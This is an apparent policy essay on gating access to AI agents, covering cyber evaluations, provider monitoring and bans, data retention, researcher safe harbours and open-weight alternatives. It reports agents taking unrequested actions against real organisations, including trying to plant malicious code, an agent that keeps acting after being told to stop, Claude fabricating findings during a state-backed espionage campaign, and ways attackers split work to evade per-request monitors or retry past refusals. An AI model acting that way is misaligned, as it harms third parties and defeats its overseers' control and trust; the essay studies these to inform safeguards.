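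After 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least about 78% of the time on this network under the same conditions. This uses the same statistics as for accident-free runs. The result doesn't extend to other networks, because all 12 runs attacked the same one.

The conditions favoured the model. The institute had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model more initial access than intended. Real companies often have staff or software that would notice an intruder during a five-hour attack. The security company Irregular also found limits in a separate test using real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones but none in the top "Elite" category, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%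 and 17%.

Even so, the result changes what an access decision has to guard against, because when a model can work without an expert, the number of skilled attackers does much less to limit the number of attacks. At the median cost, $10,000 would pay for about 59 attempts, which could run at the same time. The $500 monthly limit on OpenAI's Build usage tier would pay for nearly three. Usage tiers therefore offer little protection here, and most of the protection has to come from the safeguards and from vetting the people for whom OpenAI relaxes them.

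The people in Daybreak Red are the customers for whom OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Some safeguards remain, so their access is not the same as the institute's, but it is closer to it than public access is. The result is therefore most relevant to approved organisations and to anyone who steals their credentials. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre drew a broader lesson and told organisations to reassess their resilience.

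OpenAI's risk ratings already take autonomy into account. Under its Preparedness Framework for dangerous capabilities, a model's cybersecurity risk is "Critical" if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. The risk is also "Critical" if the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and the institute believes its results support the rating.

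OpenAI considers what a model can do without a person when deciding how tightly to restrict it, but once OpenAI has approved a customer, Daybreak's rules don't depend on whether a person is present.

### Trusted customers with unattended agents

A team can meet the conditions of Anthropic's Red Team Access and still leave an agent running unsupervised. Suppose a bank's in-house red team has this access, having proved its identity and skill and passed background checks. On Friday its leader, who is authorised to approve tests, approves one of the payroll system, starts an agent and goes home, and nobody checks what the agent does until Monday.

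Vetting makes it unlikely that the bank wants to cause harm, but it does much less to prevent the agent from going beyond its task. During a routine cybersecurity evaluation, the AI Security Institute found agents taking actions that nobody had asked for against real people and organisations. It reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found 19 such actions, by Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute knew of no resulting harm.

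The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the misuse filters, so the figure does not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. But few applicants would be more trustworthy than a government body that tests AI. Better vetting of customers would not have changed this result, or the AI Security Institute's later finding, from simulations, that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

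Neither cybersecurity programme limits how long an agent may run or how many steps it may take without approval. The closest rule is Anthropic's requirement that staff review the results a managed service delivers to its client, but this review happens after the agent has acted on the client's systems.

The programmes do more to establish accountability. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to name a team leader, and OpenAI's biology customers name someone to oversee access. Those people are responsible for a team or an institution, and need not supervise an agent while it runs. Anthropic also keeps a record of the model's side of the work, normally for 30 days with Mythos. OpenAI's Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, though customers may have it under a separate arrangement. Neither company's record would show everything a tool did on the bank's own computers.

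The control on outgoing connections is probably the bank's most useful protection over the weekend. If the network lets the agent reach only the payroll system and Anthropic's servers, the agent can't tamper with an outside project, whatever it tries. Like the independent speed limit on a hospital robot, this control doesn't depend on anyone watching. A general agent tier could copy it for agents that don't need to contact outside parties, but it would be much less suitable for an agent that books hotels.

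For Daybreak, OpenAI added a field to API requests in which customers declare a particular kind of use, and tied permissions to it. A provider could do the same for unattended agent runs, with an administrator deciding which projects may use the setting. Security teams have a good reason to turn Daybreak on because they get fewer refusals. People who run ordinary agents would also need a reason to declare their use, such as higher usage limits, or most would leave the field empty.

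The admission process would be much harder to copy for agent use. Reviewers can check a security tester's certifications, accreditations and published discoveries, but no register lists people who supervise agents well. Anthropic's Red Team reviews take longer than two weeks even though they cover a small profession. A provider that reviewed everyone who wanted to leave a coding agent running overnight would have far more applicants and far less evidence about each. It would do better to admit them automatically and use its reviewers' time on agents that can reach other people's systems, money or personal records.

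## Monitoring, suspension and appeal

A provider that admits most agents automatically has to catch the dangerous ones while they run. Anthropic and OpenAI first run automated checks on individual requests, then look for patterns across an account, and can eventually close the account. The later steps depend on records of what a customer's agents did, but business customers have pushed both companies to keep fewer such records.

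### From a flagged request to a ban

According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company looks for violations with classifiers, reasoning models and lists of known forbidden material. Its staff may review what these systems flag. Anthropic has safeguards that block or limit some answers in real time. Its Usage Policy says a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation, so a developer whose agent runs into one shouldn't lose the account for that alone.

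Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on how much violating behaviour it finds across the whole account, so repeated violations count for more. OpenAI can also warn customers about abnormal patterns of use, which might include many agents all starting at midnight. A warning leaves the account open, but OpenAI may deactivate it if the customer doesn't fix the problem within a set time. It may also suspend an account temporarily if someone seems to have broken into it.

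Anthropic's stronger measures are to throttle, limit, suspend or end access. OpenAI can also limit or end access, and it considers how serious the violation was and whether the customer has broken the rules before. OpenAI has people review activity flagged for possible violence because automated systems can miss intent. If the reviewers confirm an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI may also close the user's other accounts.

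These measures suit a person using a model directly better than an agent. A warning sent at 2 a.m. may not be read until the run is over. If a company's 200 programmers share one API account, throttling it over one agent's behavior slows everyone's agents. Neither company lists pausing a single run until its deployer replies, a measure Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024.

### Why an agent's work is hard to judge

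Suppose an agent lists the computers on a company's network, checks which programs they run, and tries a password it found in a settings file. An administrator might ask for all of this during routine maintenance, and a hired security tester or a thief would do much the same.

A check on one request covers only one step of an agent's work. A late request from a single agent often repeats much of the earlier work, which gives the check more context, but a subagent may receive only its own small task. An attacker can also split the work between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages, so each provider may see only a harmless part.

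Even the complete record may not show whether a user was testing a system or attacking it, because the difference is the owner's permission. Anthropic allows users to test the security of systems they own, systems whose owner has authorised the test, and systems covered by a company's published programme for reporting flaws. The provider can't tell from a request whether the user has that permission. Evidence of honest work elsewhere doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic found one attacker who claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted.

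An agent can also go wrong when its deployer means no harm. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of a system that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. The provider should end that run quickly, but banning the customer would punish the person who tried to stop it.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' systems. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

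Claude carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, with separate agents handling small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic based the estimate on the volume and pace of the requests. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, far faster than anyone could type. The model also took in much more data than it produced as text, which suggests it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a reader.

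Anthropic eventually detected the operation because of its sustained activity, then spent ten days working out how far it extended. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The report gives no start date for the campaign, so it does not show how long the attackers had been active before the investigation.

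People were supervising these agents. The operators chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. That resembles level 4 on the five-level scale, where the user is an approver. An agent tier triggered by a lack of human approval could therefore have missed the campaign. Conditions meant to compensate for missing supervision would have done little, because the supervisors wanted the attack to succeed. Verified identity and limits on what the agent could reach would have been more relevant.

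The investigation also showed that agents' records can be unreliable evidence. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made data up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The attackers had to check its claims, and so does anyone investigating a break-in. An agent's logged claim that it entered a system doesn't prove that it did, and investigators may need the target's own records to find out.

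### Threat reports in 2026

In a later, larger Anthropic study of attackers, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage.

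Counting suspicious techniques was a poor way to find the most dangerous accounts. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27. The espionage group scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out for how it used agents to link its techniques together. Anthropic is therefore developing signals for autonomous work over many steps, in addition to blocking individual requests.

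About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, but risk scores were statistically indistinguishable between attackers who used only the chat, only the API or only coding tools. Knowing which product an attacker used therefore helps little in judging how dangerous they are. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. They studied only accounts that Anthropic had caught and could describe in detail, so their figures don't show how common misuse is among Claude Code's users or what undetected attackers were doing.

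Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It reports that the autonomous methods seen in the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and automated most stages of its work. People intervened mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

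Some attacks moved much faster than a human investigation could. In one, criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one stolen developer token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Investigators who take ten days can still identify the people responsible and warn later targets, but only a check during the run could have prevented that loss.

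In the same set of cases, an attacker used an API key stolen from a legitimate customer to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Vetting the customer would not have helped, because the customer had done nothing wrong. A declared purpose might have helped. If the customer had registered the key for answering shoppers' questions, its sudden use to probe networks could have revealed the misuse.

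Anthropic found only one case of this misuse on its Fable or Mythos models, which involved copying a model through its outputs. This is encouraging, but Fable had been on sale for less than three months when the reporting period ended. The report also covers notable cases that Anthropic detected, not a representative sample of misuse.

OpenAI's most recent case studies contain less about agents. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that produced social media posts and cartoons about American technology policy. OpenAI banned the accounts. Most of the posts it identified got little or no observable engagement. The operators also asked for code to automate social media logins, but people were requesting the content, and the report describes no autonomous campaign like the one Anthropic found.

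### Data retention and its exceptions

Comparing many requests requires storing them. OpenAI stores API prompts, responses and classifier results for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. Business customers can, with approval, keep their content out of these logs, but they then become responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's hosted agent service isn't eligible for zero data retention, so OpenAI keeps records of the sessions it is best placed to follow in full.

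Anthropic went further in June 2026 with a 30-day retention rule for its Mythos-class models, the same rule that Bedrock customers met with Claude Fable 5. It applies on every platform, even to customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) argues that large-scale extortion and espionage become visible only across many requests. Staff can't read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can see it in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access.

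Many customers objected to the data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. After discussions with more than 100 business customers, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which store the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default retention period. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without retention for their internal applications.

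OpenAI had announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Its automated checks look for patterns across related requests, while the customer controls the storage or the encryption keys.

| Arrangement | Where the text is kept | Who can read it | Can software compare past requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | OpenAI, up to 30 days | OpenAI staff may review flagged content | Yes |
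| OpenAI, zero retention | Not kept, except images flagged as possible child abuse | No OpenAI staff, apart from those images | No |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | The customer | Yes |
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos by default | Anthropic or the cloud platform, at least 30 days | A few approved reviewers, in limited cases | Yes |
| Anthropic, temporary exception for Fable | Not kept | No Anthropic staff | No |
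| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's own cloud account | People the customer chooses | Yes |

Keeping the text with the customer works well when someone has stolen the customer's key, because the customer wants to find the thief and can share the full record. It works much less well when the customer is the attacker. OpenAI then receives only the type and severity of the alert, while the customer holds the evidence. OpenAI must either act on the alert alone or wait for an explanation that may be false. Microsoft has warned customers of its own OpenAI service that detecting abuse may be less accurate without human review.

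If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can notify a customer that a particular model no longer qualifies for zero retention, then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag.

Thirty days can also be too short. If Anthropic had discovered the stolen API key on its 21st day of use and records lasted 30 days, the first day's records would have disappeared nine days later, before a ten-day investigation was over. But for some commercial products, Anthropic keeps flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Investigators may therefore be unable to reconstruct the beginning of a long operation unless a classifier flagged its first, least suspicious steps.

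### How a separate tier would change detection

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The share of flags that are correct is:

correct share = correct flags / (correct flags + false flags)

The detector correctly flags 90 accounts and wrongly flags about 1,000. If the provider banned every flagged account without human review, 92% of the banned customers would be innocent.

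If the provider creates an agent tier with 20,000 accounts and uses the same detector, the result depends on how many of the malicious accounts are in the tier.

| Group | Accounts | Malicious accounts | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separate tier | 1,000,000 | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Agent tier, if 80 attackers enter | 20,000 | 80 | 72 | 20 | 78% |
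| Everyone else in that case | 980,000 | 20 | 18 | 980 | 2% |
| Agent tier, if 8 attackers enter | 20,000 | 8 | 7 | 20 | 26% |
| Everyone else in that case | 980,000 | 92 | 83 | 980 | 8% |

The tier changes where staff should look first, but it doesn't improve the detector. In each case, the detector produces about 90 correct flags and 1,000 false ones in total. If 80 attackers are in the tier, staff can find 72 of them by reviewing 92 accounts. At one hour per review, that takes 92 hours, compared with 1,090 to review every flagged account. If only eight attackers are in the tier, staff find seven there, and the other 83 correct flags are mixed in with 980 false ones outside it.

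A separate tier helps monitoring only if risky users must enter it. If the tier were voluntary, honest companies would join for the higher limits, and attackers would keep using ordinary accounts. To make entry compulsory in practice, the provider would have to reserve for the tier something attackers need, such as high request rates or tools that act on other people's systems. Even then, someone with a stolen API key would get the access of the victim's tier.

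Putting every user of a coding agent in the tier would probably cover most attackers, since about 80% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had misused Claude Code, but it would also cover all of Claude Code's honest users. If half of the 1,000,000 accounts were in the tier along with 80 attackers, staff would receive 72 correct flags and about 500 false ones, so only 13% of the flags would be correct.

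The calculation also assumes that the detector is equally accurate for agents and everyone else. Agents send more requests and do more work that looks like an attack, so the detector could well make more mistakes with them. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the honest accounts in the 20,000-account tier, it would produce about 199 false flags alongside the 72 correct ones. Only about a quarter of the flags would then be correct, which is no better than if only eight attackers had entered.

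### Bans, appeals and wrongly blocked work

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. Figures for earlier periods come from older editions and from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). No AI Lockout, a campaign about people who lose access to AI accounts, repeats Anthropic's figures for appeals in late 2025.

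| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In each of these three periods, there were about 3.5% as many appeals as bans. The rate was higher, at about 5%, in the first half of 2025, for which Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) counted 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals. The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have reviewed appeals more thoroughly, but the figures don't show which.

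Anthropic's figures don't show the rate of wrongful bans either. Reversals amount to about 0.4% of the bans in the first half of 2026, but some people who lost accounts by mistake won't have appealed. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that were appealed, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts, which is probably far too high because someone who opens hundreds of accounts to send spam has little reason to appeal each ban. Anthropic also doesn't break down the totals by product or reason, so we can't tell how many of the banned accounts were running agents.

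Someone who loses a Claude account can still log in to fill out an appeal form and, usually, export their data. If Anthropic puts an organisation on hold, a member whose own account is in good standing can request a review. Anthropic has warned that replies are taking longer than normal. OpenAI takes appeals through a link in its notice or an online form, and aims to finish reviews within ten business days under its process for Britain's Online Safety Act. A shop that depends on an agent for customer service could go without it for two weeks while waiting for a review.

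Google's process can also be slow. In *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026), an Antigravity user reported waiting over 90 hours for a decision Google had promised within 72. The user had found a connection to OpenCode, an outside coding agent, on the account despite not using it. No AI Lockout complains that a public post sometimes gets a faster response than a private appeal. The developer whose whole Google account was suspended in November got it back the day after he posted about it, though the post may not have been the reason.

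Agents make appeals harder because the account holder may not know what the agent did. A developer who was asleep during the run can't explain a suspicious command without a record of it. The logs in the example tier would therefore protect honest deployers as well as help investigators, especially when the provider has kept no logs of its own.

Anthropic's totals count banned accounts, not refused requests, so they cannot be used to measure how often security work is wrongly blocked. OpenAI's description of its moderation contains no error rate either. Both companies' verification programmes reduce these blocks for some security professionals, and could also help to measure them. After confirming that an applicant's work is authorised, a provider could review the requests it blocked before approval and count how many it should have allowed. This would require the provider to have kept the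 requests, and the result would apply mainly to people who apply for verification.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's September report includes technical indicators, such as traces of the attackers' software, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Microsoft had described one of the Russian-linked group's methods in July, which supports Anthropic's account of that method but doesn't confirm how much of the work Claude did. The 2025 espionage report named no targets and listed no such indicators, so its central estimate of 80–90% rests on records that only Anthropic can see.

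The EU's Digital Services Act requires reporting on government orders, user complaints, and the use of automated tools and human moderators, according to a letter accompanying OpenAI's report (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic's report under the same law covers only certain features of its Claude.ai app. Neither the required reporting nor the voluntary figures show outsiders how many harmful agent runs went undetected.

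An outside auditor could estimate a provider's detection rate by staging attacks. The auditor would run a known mix of harmful-looking and legitimate agents against systems built for the purpose, without telling the provider's monitoring staff which accounts were involved. If the provider caught 90 of 100 staged attackers, its true detection rate for attacks like these would probably be between about 83% and 94%. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate was below 0.1%, the auditor would need to run about 3,000 legitimate accounts without a single false flag. The provider would have to agree to the exercise, since OpenAI bans unsolicited safety testing and Anthropic forbids unauthorized attempts to get around its safeguards.

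## Costs and benefits for developers, users and safety

Outside auditors need a provider's agreement to stage attacks, and a stricter access tier would make many other people depend on similar agreements. Under the example tier, deployers must give a verified name, keep logs, name a contact who answers at night and reapply every six months. These conditions could make agents safer, but developers and users would bear most of the burden, and some of the people refused access would use another model.

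### Small firms and large customers

A large company can give the paperwork to its existing compliance staff, but a two-person firm has to take time away from building its product. An application takes about as long for one agent as for a thousand. If each application takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, two a year cost $8,000. That is two-thirds of annual model spending for a firm that spends $1,000 a month, but only a third of 1% for a customer that spends $200,000 a month.

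Waiting for approval is also harder on small firms. Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access take longer than two weeks, and a start-up with one product may have nothing to sell until it gets an answer.

Developers who find the conditions too expensive can use cheaper models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer who said an hour of AI-assisted coding cost about $10 with a top American model and under 50 cents with DeepSeek. It also reports evidence that US firms are moving work to Chinese models to save money. The saving is smaller with the strongest open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the best one scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much.

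Some developers would gain from a tier. A company with a steady workload would benefit from automatic admission and higher limits for its declared agents, and an honest deployer could use good logs to contest a ban. Clear published conditions would also spare developers the guesswork that followed Anthropic's changing statements about OpenClaw.

### Access that ends overnight

On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel of the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the order came three days after Fable 5's launch. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because applying the order selectively would have been difficult, so American developers running agents on Fable 5 also lost access.

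Identity checks might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans. They would also have made it easier to cut off everyone else, which gives customers abroad a reason to distrust such checks.

Companies usually give some warning before they change their own rules. OpenAI published its November rules on 21 October, 30 days before they took effect. A router that needed OpenAI's approval had those 30 days to get it, but OpenAI had set itself no deadline for deciding.

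*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that models have become infrastructure, and that sophisticated operators of infrastructure avoid depending on a single supplier. A large company can test its agents on several models and negotiate a contract for each. A small firm's cheapest way to avoid relying on one supplier is often a router that can switch models for it, and OpenAI's approval rule could make that option harder to get.

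### Outside researchers

OpenAI's Usage Policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to get around its safeguards. A university researcher who wants to measure how often an agent starts harassing customers when told to reduce cancellations would apparently need OpenAI's permission, even though the results might embarrass the company.

OpenAI may make case-by-case exceptions for specific partners, based on who they are, what they propose and their safeguards. The policy gives national security and law enforcement as its only example and describes no application process for safety researchers. It also allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" without explaining how that differs from safety testing, so developers can probably measure how often the agent finishes its task but might not be allowed to measure how often it threatens a customer.

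Researchers faced this problem before agents were common. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), companies' terms often prohibit safety research, which in effect threatens researchers with bans or legal action. VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor* reported researchers' claim that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

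In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test AI systems in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that people who test ordinary software already have such promises from companies and safeguards from the US Justice Department. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that companies commit to protecting good-faith research even when it exposes them to criticism, and that researchers commit to preserving privacy and to avoiding harm to users or disruption to the business.

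Changing the law would solve only part of the problem, because even a complete exemption from copyright law would leave a provider free to close a researcher's account. AI researchers asked the US Copyright Office for protection, and the Justice Department wrote in support of specific legal protections. The next such rulemaking was three years away, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

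OpenAI has some reason to be cautious, since a thief could describe any attack as research. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests writing a safe harbour into each evaluation agreement that lists protected activities and when protection ends. It concedes that this could make agreements more complex and costly, which would favour established evaluators over doctoral students. A published safe harbour with the same conditions for everyone would be fairer. Without one, researchers have the most freedom with open-weight models, and agents built on the strongest closed models may get less independent scrutiny.

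Deployers could benefit from similar protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours modelled on rules that reduce penalties for organisations that look for violations systematically, disclose them promptly and correct them. Under an agent tier, a deployer who reported an accident and fixed the cause could keep their account, except in serious or bad-faith cases. This would remove one reason to hide accidents.

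### What users gain and give up

An access tier that includes a contact for stopping agents could let somebody end the run the same night if a traveller's agent keeps writing to the same 30 hotels. A user whose agent spends $240 on the wrong ink would gain less. He already knows that his contract makes him responsible, and a verified identity wouldn't return his money. He would need a separate promise, such as a refund when an agent exceeds a limit its user has set.

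Traceability requires users to give up personal information. An identity check gives a provider or its contractor a copy of the user's passport and perhaps a face scan. Logs can reveal more, because an agent that manages someone's email may send the provider messages about illness, debts and family quarrels. Other people wrote many of those messages and never agreed to the provider's terms. If the provider keeps a verified name with the logs, a leak or an official demand for data does more damage than it would with anonymous text.

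A provider could reduce the risk by storing names and logs separately and joining them only after an incident. But some people with confidential work, such as doctors and lawyers, may still prefer to run an open-weight model on their own machines, and they are the kind of careful deployers a provider would want to keep.

Tiered access could also leave users with fewer agents to choose from. If every harness needed a provider's approval, small open-source projects would probably struggle most, since they often have no company to sign the contract and no one on call at night.

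### Three principles for agents on the web

A similar dispute concerns whether websites may block agents that act for their visitors. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes three principles for settling it. The last column below adapts them to model access.

| Principle | On a website | In access to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | People entitled to use a service may ordinarily use it through an agent they have authorised | Customers may ordinarily choose their harness, within the allowance they paid for |
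| Two-way transparency | The website discloses what it blocks and why, and the agent identifies itself and whom it acts for | The provider publishes its conditions and explains refusals, and the deployer declares unattended use |
| Proportional restriction | Limits address concrete risks by the least restrictive means | The same test applies to identity checks, logs and usage limits |

Pattison and colleagues compare an agent to a browser, because the user is already entitled to visit the website and is only doing so by a different means. This argument applies only partly to model access. Customers are entitled to use a model only as their contract allows, and an agent can use far more of it than a person typing. The comparison fits the choice of harness better. A subscriber who stays within the allowance has a fair claim to use it through OpenClaw as well as Claude Code, though the provider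 could charge for any extra cost.

The principle of transparency also applies well to model providers. OpenAI would publish its criteria for approving routers, and Anthropic would state plainly whether a Claude plan covers OpenClaw. Pattison and colleagues argue that a website that secretly degrades agents' access may be deceiving its customers under US consumer law. The same objection would apply to a provider that secretly slowed unattended agents.

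They also allow for anonymity. Where a person could visit a website without giving a name, the agent should be able to show that somebody has authorised it without identifying that person. An agent tier could adopt this for agents that deal with outsiders. For example, a hotel would learn that a traceable person was behind the agent's messages, but the provider would not share the person's name.

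A restriction is proportionate if it helps achieve a legitimate aim, no milder measure would achieve the same aim, and its costs do not outweigh its benefits. Legitimate aims include preventing fraud, limiting server load and protecting other people's privacy, but probably not protecting a company's competitive position. Evidence of risk can come from incidents or from safety tests that show a credible way for harm to occur, so a provider need not wait for serious harm before restricting access.

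Requiring a passport from everyone who leaves an agent running would help a provider trace deployers. For the overnight repair, however, a payment record and a working telephone number would probably be enough, so the requirement fails the second part of the test. It might pass all three parts for an agent that can write to 10,000 strangers, because a false name could leave every victim without recourse.

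Model providers have a harder time than website operators judging whether a restriction is necessary. A website operator can see what an agent does on the site and block a single harmful action. A provider often can't see the action, so it may have no milder option than the restriction.

### When people switch models

A provider can no longer identify a deployer or stop its agent if the deployer moves elsewhere. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023), a study of how propagandists might use AI, concludes that restrictions on users work only if enough institutions adopt strong ones to "box out bad actors". Otherwise, propagandists can move to models with weaker rules. The paper calls this a collective action problem, because companies that want to sell their models have strong incentives to avoid burdensome reviews of customers.

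The effect depends on how many people switch and how well the other model serves them:

net reduction = harmful projects turned away × (1 − share that switch × relative success)

Suppose 100 harmful projects would all have succeeded, and a tier blocks 60 of them. If 40 of those switch to another model and half of the 40 succeed there, the net reduction is 40 projects, not 60. The table shows the net reduction under other assumptions.

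| Projects that switch | 15% as successful | 50% as successful | 60% as successful | Equally successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 60 | 57 | 50 | 48 | 40 |
| 40 of 60 | 54 | 40 | 36 | 20 |
| 60 of 60 | 51 | 30 | 24 | 0 |

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten, which makes Kimi about 15% as successful. On average, it reached step 17, about 60% as far as the leading US models, which reached step 28.5. The 15% figure is more relevant to an attacker who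 needs control of the whole network, and the 60% figure to one who can profit from getting part of the way.

One success in ten runs is weak evidence, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. An attacker can also retry, and ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each would succeed at least once about 65% of the time, as often as a single attempt with the better closed models. Ten attempts would give a real company more chances to notice the attacker than one would, but the test network had no defenders.

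The estimate also assumes that every project would have succeeded before the tier existed. If only 65% would have, turning away 60 projects prevents 39 successes. If 40 projects switch and 10% of them succeed, those four successes lower the net reduction to 35.

Turning away careless deployers may not reduce accidents, because they may switch to a weaker model, which can make more mistakes. Suppose the tier excludes 60 careless deployers who would each have caused one accident. If 40 of them switch to a model that causes accidents 1.5 times as often, they still cause 60 accidents, so the tier has prevented none. Providers would probably do better to keep careless but honest deployers and limit what their agents can spend or reach.

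### The gap between closed and open-weight models

The best open-weight models are roughly three to four and a half months behind closed models on general measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

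The gap seems larger in cybersecurity. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the lag was four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months in October but used different tests, so the two results don't show whether the gap grew again. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI research on software flaws, found that open-weight models took up to 10 months to match the first system at discovering flaws and 14 months at confirming them.

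Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public ones and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results may be a better guide to performance on new tasks.

Open-weight models are already capable enough to cause some harms. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. An attacker who wanted only this would lose little by switching from a closed model to an open-weight one, even if closed models were much more capable.

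People who switch to an open-weight model also escape most safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cybersecurity tasks, but AISI got around the refusals with a few repeat attempts. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models it used for comparison.

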